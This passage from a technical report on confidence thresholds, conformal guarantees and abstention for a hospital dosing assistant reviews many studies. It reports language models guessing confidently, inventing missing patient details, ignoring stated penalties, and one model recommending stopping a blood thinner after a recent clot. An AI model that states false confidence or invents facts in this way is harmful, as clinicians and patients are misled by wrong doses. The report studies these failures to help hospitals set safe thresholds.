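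Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 loses 250 points, even though the selective error at 0.7 is only 9.3%. That is below the break-even rate of 10%, at which nine right answers offset one wrong one. But this figure is an average over all the answers shown, and the 250 added by lowering the threshold are wrong 20% of the time, much more often than those above 0.9. A hospital that sets a target for average error will therefore tend to show more answers than its own weighting of errors justifies.

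### The risk–coverage curve

Plotting selective error against coverage gives a *risk–coverage curve*. In the example, selective error is 4% at 50% coverage, 9.3% at 75%, 14.4% at 90% and 20% when the assistant answers everything. The costs determine which point on the curve the hospital should choose, but they don't change the curve itself.

The shape of the curve depends on discrimination. If the scores were random, the error would stay at 20% however many answers the assistant withheld. If every correct answer outscored every wrong one, the error would be zero up to 80% coverage and then rise.

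Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the least that any system must withhold. If the model is wrong on a share *μ* of all questions and the hospital wants a selective error of at most *α*, the share withheld must be at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

To reduce its error rate from 20% to 4%, the assistant has to withhold at least 16.7% of its answers. In the example it withholds 50% because its confidence scores rank the answers imperfectly. Better scores could bring the 50% closer to 16.7%, but only a more accurate model can lower the 16.7%.

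Real curves can be much worse. The Qwen model in Mariya's test was wrong on 43.9% of the English questions. When it answered only the 20% of questions it was most confident about, its error rate fell to 9.8%. With perfect ranking, it could have reached that rate by abstaining on 38% of the questions instead of 80%. At *L* = 9, its answers to that 20% would have earned only about 0.02 points each on average. This was a small model compressed to run on a single cheap chip, so a hospital should expect better from a current model, but the hospital should still plot the curve before promising a particular coverage.

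If nobody can agree on *L*, the hospital can start with how many questions its staff can take. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used a system that sorted wildlife photographs into those with and without animals. They chose its cut-offs to maximize the combined accuracy of people and software while capping the share of photographs that went to people at 1%. If the hospital's pharmacists could take 100 of the 1,000 dosing questions, the same approach would put the threshold at 0.5. That threshold makes good use of the pharmacists, but at *L* = 9 it loses 400 points, so meeting a staffing limit doesn't ensure that the remaining answers are safe.

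### A middle tier for answers that need checking

So far the assistant either shows an answer or withholds it. It could also show the answer with an instruction to check the dose against the source before using it. Suppose checking costs *k* points and catches a share *d* of the errors, and that a caught error earns 0, like an abstention. A checked answer is then worth

$$p - (1-p)(1-d)L - k$$

This "check this" tier has the best chance of being useful at the old threshold, *p* = *L*/(1 + *L*), where showing and withholding are both worth 0. At that point the checked answer is worth *dL*/(1 + *L*) − *k*, which is positive only if

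$$d > \frac{k(1+L)}{L}$$

With *L* = 9 and *k* = 0.2, the hospital should drop the tier unless checking catches more than 22% of errors. Below that rate, the tier is worse than the two-way choice at every score. With *L* = 3, the minimum rises to 27%, because each caught error saves less.

Passing this test means checking is the best choice for some range of confidence. The range runs from (*k* + (1 − *d*)*L*)/(1 + (1 − *d*)*L*), where checking starts to beat withholding, to 1 − *k*/(*dL*), where the answer is reliable enough that checking is no longer worth the time. The next table applies this to the top two bands of the example, again with *L* = 9 and *k* = 0.2.

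| Errors caught | Best range for checking | Top 500 answers: shown / checked | Next 250 answers: withheld / checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 to 0.96 | 300 / 290 | 0 / −75 |
| 80% | 0.71 to 0.97 | 300 / 344 | 0 / 60 |

If checks catch half the errors, the tier is useful in principle, but neither band should go into it. If they catch 80%, the 250 middling answers become worth showing, but the top 500 should be checked too, which leaves no answers for doctors to use unchecked. If the penalty for checking were 0.3 points instead of 0.2, only the middle band would need checking, which is what most designers intend. Whether a three-tier design makes sense can therefore depend on a small difference in how long a check takes.

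This model is only an illustration, and the values of *L*, *k* and *d* are invented. A hospital would have to estimate its own. The model assumes that all wrong doses are equally harmful, although a tenfold overdose is worse than a slightly low dose. It also assumes that checking never makes a doctor reject a correct answer, and that *d* is the same for every answer. The last assumption is the weakest, because a doctor who has to check everything may check less carefully. A later section covers how often people check at all.

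### Choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee

The example treated the error rate at each threshold as exact, but 1,000 graded answers give only an estimate. *Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that use graded examples to provide guarantees about new cases, without assuming that the model's scores are calibrated.

In its basic form, the method gives a set of possible answers to a question. For example, it can start with 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers. Each question's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct option, and *q* is the 90th smallest score. If a new question comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than *q*. The system therefore lists every option for which 1 minus the model's probability is at most *q*, and the list contains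 the correct option at least 90% of the time.

Mariya found that the guarantee held to within 0.6 percentage points in all 24 settings tested. It was often useless, though, because it can hold even when a model can't identify the right answer, as long as the model's lists include enough of the options. At the 90% level, Qwen's lists for the English questions contained 63% of the options on average, and a quarter of them contained every option.

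The dosing assistant needs a single answer or none. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, adapted a related method, *conformal risk control*, to this choice. Out of *n* graded answers, let *W* be the number of wrong ones that score above a candidate threshold. The method picks the lowest threshold at which

$$\frac{W+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

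The added 1 allows for the next answer being wrong. With 1,000 answers and *α* at 8%, the threshold of 0.7 passes because 71/1,001 is 7.1%. The threshold of 0.5 fails at 13.1%.

The guarantee here is that at most 8% of all questions will lead to a wrong answer on the screen. Doctors see only the answers on the screen, and at this threshold 9.3% of those are wrong. The gap can be far larger. If an assistant answers one question in ten and gets half of those wrong, its error rate is 5% across all questions but 50% among the answers doctors see. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that the error rate among the answers given is more useful, and for doctors it is. A hospital that buys a system with a "guaranteed" error rate should ask which of the two rates is guaranteed.

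The guarantee from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also holds only on average over all the sets of graded answers that the hospital might have drawn. A hospital that drew an easy set could end up with a threshold that is too low and have no way of knowing.

A stricter method guards against this with a *Clopper–Pearson bound*, the highest error rate still plausible given the errors observed. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which takes the lowest threshold whose bound is within the target. Suppose the hospital wants a selective error of at most 10%, with 95% confidence. At a threshold of 0.9, the 20 errors in 500 answers give a bound of 5.8%, which passes. At 0.7, the 70 errors in 750 give a bound of 11.3%, which fails, even though the observed rate is 9.3%.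 To certify 0.7 at the same observed rate, pharmacists would have to grade more than 7,000 answers instead of 1,000.

Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one can select a threshold that passed by chance. Kotte's procedure addresses this by starting at the strictest threshold, loosening it step by step, and stopping at the first failure. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain the danger in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*. As the threshold loosens, each extra correct answer lowers the observed error rate and each extra wrong one raises it, so a rule that searches for the loosest passing threshold tends to stop where the rate is low by chance. Wang and colleagues constructed a case in which a published rule of this type misses its target on new questions. Their method starts from a threshold that separate data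 have shown to be safe and loosens it by only a limited number of answers.

Something similar may have happened in a medical test. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, had two models extract findings and body parts from 100 chest X-ray reports. They chose the loosest threshold at which the observed error was at most 10%, with no safety margin. Of the items the system then accepted, 12.4% were wrong for GPT-4.1 and 13.0% for Llama 4 Maverick. Items from the same report are also likely to share errors, so the test had fewer independent data points than items.

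### How a change in the questions voids the guarantee

All these guarantees require the graded answers and the new ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A hospital can break this condition even if it doesn't change the software.

Suppose that 400 of the 500 answers in the example's top band concerned adults, with 4 errors, and 100 concerned children, with 16 errors. The overall error rate is 4%. If the hospital then opens a children's ward and half the questions in that band are about children, the error rate rises to 8.5%, although neither the threshold nor the assistant has changed. The error rate for children was already 16% before the ward opened, so at *L* = 9 those answers were already doing more harm than good.

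Salem and colleagues measured this effect on general-knowledge and science questions with three small models. After a mild change in the mix of question groups, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded its target in up to 47% of trials. When each group had its own threshold, the two more accurate models never exceeded the target on the easier of two benchmarks, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder benchmark, the models mostly abstained altogether.

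Separate thresholds also need enough graded answers in every group. Even if a group has no errors, pharmacists have to grade 29 shown answers to certify with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. For a rarely used drug, a hospital may not see 299 questions in several years.

A confidence threshold that works for drug labels overall can fail for particular sections. Shrestha and Kim had GPT-4.1 extract facts from 1,000 official US drug labels and used another model to grade the results. Overall, 97.7% of the facts were correct, so the system could accept all of them and stay within a 5% error target. But only 74.3% of the facts from the sections on use in children were correct, and no threshold could bring those within the target. For drug interactions, the system had to reject 60% of the facts to meet it. A single threshold would have accepted all of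 these facts with the same level of trust, even though these sections are among those a prescriber most needs to get right.

Larger changes make thresholds less reliable. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, and the error exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. These were hard cases because the models were wrong on at least 40% of the new questions, so any method would have had to withhold at least a third of the answers to meet the target. A monitoring method that kept learning from new grades stayed within the target in all 16 cases, but it needed grades for withheld answers as well as shown ones. Kotte proved that grades for shown answers alone can't guarantee meeting the target under arbitrary change, so hospitals that grade only the answers doctors see won't have that guarantee.

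The guarantee can fail even if the questions stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated models on answers they gave alone, then showed them wrong answers from other AI agents. The rate guaranteed to be 90% fell to 74%. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) deals with changes to how a model runs, which can alter its scores on identical questions. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that thresholds set on one model's statements were unreliable for another's. A hospital should therefore treat a new model, a new prompt or a new document library as a reason to grade a fresh set of answers.

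### Thresholds in clinical systems

Withholding a few answers can greatly reduce the error rate when confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* describes a model that made 34 errors in 1,000 cases. An abstention rule withheld 18 answers, 12 of which were wrong, and the error rate among the remaining answers fell from 3.4% to 2.2%. The rule was worth using as long as the penalty for a wrong classification was more than half the reward for a right one.

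*Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (Socrates, Wright and colleagues, 2025) had less success. It gave GPT-4o the records of 92 older emergency patients who were taking 626 medicines between them. The model first had to find published criteria that might justify stopping each medicine, then decide whether to recommend stopping it. It did the first step well, but only 47% of its recommendations to stop were right. Acting on all of them would therefore do net harm even if a wrong recommendation did only as much harm as a right one did good. In one case, the model suggested stopping a blood thinner for a patient who had recently had a clot.

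Socrates and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's recommendations would improve if it abstained on low-confidence cases. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of recommendations that were right with the share of needed recommendations that the model made (1 is perfect). As the model deferred more cases, F1 ranged from 0.58 to 0.69 using stated confidence, and from 0.62 to 0.73 using a score based on five repeated answers. The researchers call the improvement marginal. The repeated-answer score never fell below 54.5% for a recommendation, so a threshold of 50% would have withheld nothing. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but with newer systems too, a threshold that sounds cautious may be lower than every score the system produces.

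*An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring* (Pylarinou, Gortzis and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of language-model agents designed to monitor heart and lung patients before, during and after surgery. The prompt tells each agent to state its confidence from 0 to 1, and an agent that reports less than 0.75 must pass the case to a clinician. Some decisions, such as changes to the surgical plan, go to a clinician whatever the score. A system with a threshold also needs a way to handle answers that arrive without a score. The next section covers whether models obey thresholds written into prompts.

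Pylarinou and colleagues describe 0.75 as a cautious starting value that still needs calibration. They plan to adjust it using data from 94 patients, counting a missed handover as three times as bad as an unnecessary one. If an unnecessary handover loses the 1 point that a correct answer would have earned, that ratio means *L* = 3, and the threshold formula also gives 0.75. They plan to try ratios of 2 and 5 too, which would give thresholds of 0.67 and 0.83. They have not yet tested the design in a clinical trial.

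Without that calibration, a stated confidence of 0.75 may not mean much. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* tested a language model on predicting a dangerous loss of blood flow after a bleed in the brain. The model's stated confidence averaged about 74 out of 100 when it was right and 73 when it was wrong. About a quarter of the predictions with a confidence of 75 or more were wrong, so with *L* = 3 their gains and losses would have roughly cancelled out.

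If an agent in the surgical design leaves out its confidence score, the software records it as 0.0 and the case goes to a clinician. This default is sensible because any other rule would let an answer through with no evidence that it met the threshold. But a formatting fault can then send many routine cases to busy staff. A hospital that copies the rule should count missing scores separately from low ones so that it doesn't mistake a software fault for a series of difficult cases.

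## Whether models obey a stated threshold

A hospital can use software to compare the model's confidence score with its threshold and block any drafted answer that falls short. Or it can write the threshold into the prompt, telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, and leave the decision to the model.

Software compares a confidence score with the threshold correctly every time, although the score may be wrong. Stating the threshold in a prompt is easier to set up, since nobody has to extract a score or build a filter. But the model has to estimate its confidence, compare it with the threshold and act on the result, and hospital staff can see only whether it answered.

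Models can fail to follow even a simple condition. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

### Why models learn to guess

Kalai and colleagues blame guessing on the way developers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. A model that admits uncertainty will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers checked grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

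The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is harder to show that it explains how models behave, because that depends on how much companies train and select their models to do well on such tests.

Kalai and colleagues propose putting *explicit confidence targets* in each test's instructions. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the formula from the previous section, solved for the penalty instead of the threshold, so a target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9 points. Some exams for people also deduct points for wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT.

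Stating the confidence target in the prompt allows a single model to be cautious at 0.9 and bold at 0.1. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioral calibration*. If a test instead penalizes errors by an unstated amount, developers have to choose one level of caution, which won't suit every user. Anyone can check for behavioral calibration by asking the same questions at several targets and comparing the error rates, without seeing a confidence score. The researchers want developers to add targets to the main benchmarks, because a separate test for made-up answers would leave the other benchmarks rewarding guesses. They left open whether existing models are behaviorally calibrated.

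### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, ran a test of this kind, called RiskEval. They told ten models that a correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer lost a stated penalty. The models were also asked for a confidence estimate with each answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues varied only the penalty between runs, from 0.1 to 100 points, which raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 0.09 to 0.99. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and the extremely hard Humanity's Last Exam.

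The models abstained at nearly the same low rate whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which is reasonable, since a penalty doesn't affect the chance of being right. A second prompt that told the models to abstain if they weren't confident enough made almost no difference.

The researchers then calculated what would have happened if software had applied the cost formula to each model's stated confidence. These results are from Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 points or more.

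| Model | Mean stated confidence | Score when the model decides | Score when software decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.517 | −0.169 |

The scores are points per question divided by (1 + penalty). With penalties this high, each score is roughly minus the share of questions answered wrongly. Without the software rule, GPT-5-mini answered more than half the questions wrongly. The rule would have cut that share to about 9%.

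That is a large gain, but all three still scored below 0, the score of a system that never answers. The software helped mainly by withholding answers on an exam the models were failing. It helped Gemini 3 Flash least because that model stated high confidence in many wrong answers, which passed the threshold.

GPQA Diamond is a fairer test of whether the rule is useful, since the models could answer more of its questions correctly. The rule raised GPT-5-mini's average score across all penalties from 0.252 to 0.320 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.366 to 0.386. These gains are smaller, but the scores are well above what a system that always abstained would get.

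Wang and colleagues conclude that current models can't turn uncertainty into decisions that take account of risk, which may be too broad. The models were given only the penalty, not the threshold, so they had to calculate the threshold (99% confidence for a penalty of 100) before they could apply it. The newest model tested was Gemini 3 Flash, and larger current models may do better.

### Evidence that confidence does affect abstention

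Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions with no way to abstain, and measured its confidence from temperature-scaled token probabilities. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining and a warning that some might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

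GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its first-round confidence predicted which ones, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or wording. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, though nobody had given it a threshold.

Still, GPT-4o was poor at selecting which questions to answer. Its accuracy was 64% when it had to answer every question and only 69% on those it answered when it could abstain. The AUROC of its token-based confidence was 0.90, so software that kept the same number of answers, taking those with the highest confidence scores, should have had much higher accuracy.

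To test whether confidence affects abstention or is only correlated with it, the researchers altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model. They averaged its activations on 25 correctly answered questions where it was confident and on 25 where it was not, then subtracted the second average from the first. On 500 other questions, the unaltered model abstained 28.2% of the time. Adding the difference to its activations reduced abstention to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%.

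This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but part of the effect is built in. The researchers defined confidence here as the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstain option, so the difference they added already included some of the tendency to abstain.

In the last experiment, Kumaran and colleagues wrote a threshold into the prompt as a percentage and varied it from 0 to 100. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it followed the number only loosely. They fitted a curve to its behavior. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, the chance that GPT-4o abstains at confidence *c* and threshold *T*, both in percent, is about

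$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{T - (1.8c - 97.6)}{31}\right)$$

where σ is the function used earlier for temperature scaling. With a threshold of 70%, the curve gives these rates.

| Confidence | Withheld by software | Withheld by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | all | 87% |
| 80% | none | 68% |
| 93% | none | 50% |

The dosing assistant's answer about fluid scored 0.93. A model that behaved like this would withhold about half of such answers even though they easily meet the threshold, and would let through 13% of the answers at 60% confidence.

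GPT-4o's caution may be partly due to the prompt, which described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, with no penalty. The same prompt barely worked on Gemma 3, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, 13 of which produced more than 80% abstention at a threshold of 100%. They used the one that produced 100% abstention. A hospital could easily choose wording that fails and not discover this without testing it.

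The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Kumaran and colleagues showed that models tend to withhold the answers they are least confident about, while RiskEval showed that the cut-off for withholding an answer hardly changes with the stakes. Kumaran and colleagues also stated the threshold, whereas RiskEval left the models to derive it. Kumaran and colleagues excluded Llama 3.1 70B from their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so their results describe models that abstained more often.

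### What a better prompt can do

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to improve decisions by changing only the prompt. They told the model to state its confidence, gave it the score for each outcome and added five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining 0.4. Answering with confidence *p* has an expected score of 2*p* − 1, which is higher than the score for abstaining only when *p* is above 0.7.

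The researchers took their questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. After each abstention, they asked the model for its best guess to see whether the withheld answer would have been wrong. They also compared the prompt with software that ranked answers by stated confidence and showed the same number.

| Model | Share answered | Wrong, plain prompt (answers nearly all) | Wrong, I-CALM prompt | Wrong, software |
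|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 53.3% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 44.4% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 68.3% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

The prompt clearly beat asking the question with no extra instructions, but its results against software were mixed. Zong and colleagues report that their prompt was 28.7% better than software on average at withholding wrong answers while keeping right ones. That average combines a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini with gains of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, the oldest and weakest of the three models. All three also exceeded the 30% error rate that a threshold of 0.7 would allow if their confidence were accurate.

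Simpler wording affected the models very differently. When the prompt only told them to respond "I don't know" if uncertain, Gemini answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29% and Llama answered 0.2%.

Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should have raised the threshold from 0.7 to above 0.99, but the share of the model's answers that were wrong hardly changed, at 42.5% compared with 41.8%. This matches RiskEval. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points had a much larger effect, cutting the share to 28.5%. With that reward, though, answering is never worthwhile, and the model still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right. It seems to respond to a reward for abstaining without calculating whether answering is worthwhile. A hospital that has to rely on a prompt should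 probably describe abstaining as a good outcome instead of threatening penalties for mistakes.

### Training a model to follow the target

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed to try to teach a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a target. They put a random target in each prompt and rewarded the model accordingly. But the model abstained about equally often whatever the target, and it abstained too much even at 0, when it should always have answered.

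They then had the model state a confidence *p* and rewarded it for how that number would perform across all possible thresholds. For a threshold *t*, they set the reward at 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for abstaining, which makes answering worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right is above *t*. A model that states *p* answers at every threshold up to *p* and abstains at every higher one. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives, for a correct answer,

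$$\int_0^p 1\,dt + \int_p^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2p - p^2$$

and for a wrong one,

$$\int_0^p (-1)\,dt + \int_p^1 (2t-1)\,dt = -p^2$$

Guo and colleagues used this reward, which is highest on average when a model states its true chance of being right. One round of training therefore prepares the model for every threshold.

Wu and colleagues trained the model on mathematics only. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions.

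| Model | BeyondAIME accuracy | BeyondAIME AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B before training | 29% | 0.715 | 6% | 0.561 |
| Qwen 4B after training | 40% | 0.902 | 6% | 0.704 |
| GPT-5, not specially trained | 68% | 0.706 | 44% | 0.838 |

On mathematics, the small model became much better than GPT-5 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, although it got far fewer right. Some of this skill carried over to factual questions, but GPT-5 was still better both at answering them and at telling which of its answers were right. Dosing questions depend heavily on facts, so the SimpleQA columns are probably the better guide for a hospital. This method also moves the threshold check back into software, because the trained model only outputs a number and doesn't compare it with *t*.

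*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) returns to stating confidence targets in the prompt and explains why the earlier attempt failed. That attempt used GRPO, a common training algorithm in which the model writes several responses to the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

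Take a group of eight responses in which six abstain and two are wrong.

| | Target 0.5 | Target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer, with the division | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer, without it | −0.75 | −6.75 |

A penalty nine times as large also makes the standard deviation nine times as large, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the increase. The model therefore gets the same training signal at both targets. The same happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome. If all eight responses have the same outcome, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Only groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of the difference between targets, and He and colleagues found that these groups were rare and became rarer as training went on.

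Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. Without it, a few questions with a target of 0.99, where the penalty is 99 points, could dominate training. To prevent this, they multiply all the rewards for a question by (1 − *t*)^*b*. This factor is positive and applies to every outcome, so it doesn't change when answering is worthwhile. They raise *b* gradually from 0 to 1 during training. When they held it at 0, the abstention rate swung sharply, and when they held it at 1, the model failed to learn the difference between targets.

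RLEC made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model respond to the accuracy target in its prompt. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. With the earlier method, both figures barely changed as the target rose. Even with RLEC, accuracy at the highest target was about 9 points below the required 90% on average.

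The average hides large differences between subjects. He et al. measured how far accuracy fell short of the target, counting zero when the model met it, and averaged this over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. On school mathematics, the shortfall was zero. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, it was 0.381, compared with 0.45 for a model that got every answer wrong. A 30-billion-parameter version did little better, at 0.368. These models often failed to detect when they lacked the facts, even after training designed for that purpose.

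The study also compared RLEC with a method that trains the model to state its confidence, using the same kind of reward as Wu and colleagues, and has software apply the threshold. On a measure that rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones according to the target, the software method scored higher with the smaller model (0.235 to 0.214) and RLEC scored higher with the larger one (0.261 to 0.236). So a model can learn to follow a threshold in the prompt about as well as software can enforce one. However, if the model only answers or abstains, staff have no confidence score to record or recalibrate.

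### Questions that leave out a vital fact

All of these tests used questions with a correct answer, but in practice a doctor may ask a question that has no single answer because a detail is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg/kg, without mentioning the dog's weight. Even a model that is certain of the arithmetic cannot calculate the dose without the weight.

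AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. The questions lack context, have an unclear purpose, rest on a false premise, depend on opinion, concern recent events or have no known answer. Another language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

The 20 models tested abstained on almost all questions in one set about things nobody knows, and on almost none in a medical set called MediQ. Size made little difference, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the same models without that training. They often invented details missing from the question, or gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Allowing more reasoning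 generally reduced abstention further.

Kirichenko and colleagues also examined Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The stage that rewarded only verifiably correct answers reduced abstention, as expected from the argument of Kalai and colleagues. This result supports the argument only modestly because it comes from one family of models. The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and they abstained more when given a carefully written system prompt.

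In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) built a medical benchmark called MedAbstain from two sets of exam questions. They used four versions of each question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one from which GPT-4.1-mini had removed key details, and one with both changes. They measured uncertainty by the size of the conformal answer sets described in the previous section.

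Adding the abstain option increased uncertainty much more than removing the key details did. Part of the increase may be an artifact, because an extra option gives the model one more answer to include in its set. But the models were hardly less certain after losing facts they needed, which is worrying. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning barely changed how often the models abstained.

Human annotators then reviewed a sample of the questions with missing details and judged that abstaining was medically appropriate in 78% of cases. The model abstained in only 13% of those cases. When it abstained, the annotators agreed 71% of the time. Machcha and colleagues take this to mean that the model rarely abstained without good reason, but a model that abstained at random would have been right about 78% of the time. The percentages would fit a sample as small as 49 cases with seven abstentions,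 so the 71% is very uncertain, though the model's failure to abstain when it should have is clearer.

A hospital can prevent many of these failures without relying on the model's confidence. The software can require the patient's age, weight and kidney function before it sends a dosing question to the model.

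## When the model may fill gaps left by retrieval

The search can fail even when a dosing question is complete. The hospital's library may not cover the drug, or the retriever may return pages about the wrong kind of patient. The model may still be able to give the correct dose from its training, so the hospital has to decide in advance whether to allow that.

### Four possible situations

The outcome depends on whether retrieval finds the answer and whether the model could have given it unaided.

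| | Model knows the answer | Model does not know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Retrieval finds it** | Correct answer with a source | Correct answer with a source, thanks to retrieval alone |
| **Retrieval misses it** | Correct answer available, but no source | No correct answer available |

If a hospital allows unsourced answers when retrieval finds no answer, it will get some correct doses it would otherwise have missed, along with some invented ones. The assistant can test whether the retrieved passages contain an answer. It can't directly test whether the model can supply a correct one without them, but its confidence score gives a rough estimate.

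### Judging whether the context is sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context *C* as sufficient for a question *Q* if and only if some answer *A′* is a plausible answer to *Q* given the information in *C*. Applying this test doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Software can therefore run it before the model writes anything, unlike the support check described earlier, which needs a finished answer.

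Passages that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory are insufficient. If the retriever returns the two sepsis guidelines, one treating 30 mL/kg as a minimum and the other as a maximum, the assistant arguably lacks sufficient context for a single answer. But a withdrawn guideline that clearly states a dose counts as sufficient, because the definition allows the passages to be wrong, so a hospital can't rely on the test to catch outdated guidelines in its library.

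To automate the test, Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the question, the passages and one worked example. They prompted it to list the smaller questions it would have to settle, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, then answer them and rate the passages as sufficient (1) or insufficient (0). Its ratings matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. The reported rates imply eight mistakes, four in each direction, so it rated about one in 13 insufficient cases as sufficient. Checking whether the passages contained the known correct answer was right 81% of the time, but that method can't be used on a new question whose answer isn't known.

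A cheaper model reached 88%. It read the documents in chunks of 1,600 tokens and judged the whole set sufficient if any one chunk was. That could cause errors with doses, since the standard dose may be in one chunk and the reduction for kidney disease in another.

Insufficient context is common even in carefully built tests. The automatic rater found it in 55% of questions from Musique, which require combining several facts and come with their own passages. It also found it in 23% of questions from FreshQA, even though people picked the supporting web pages by hand.

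### How models behave without sufficient context

On the hand-labeled cases with insufficient context, the models abstained only about half to three-quarters of the time.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 73% | 19% |

When Gemini 1.5 Pro did answer, it was right about 20% of the time. But on the larger standard benchmarks, Joren and colleagues found that the leading models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the context was insufficient. The researchers think most of these correct answers came from knowledge the models already had. Some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in others the passages held part of the answer and the model supplied the rest. How much a hospital would gain from unsourced answers therefore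 depends heavily on which questions its library fails to cover.

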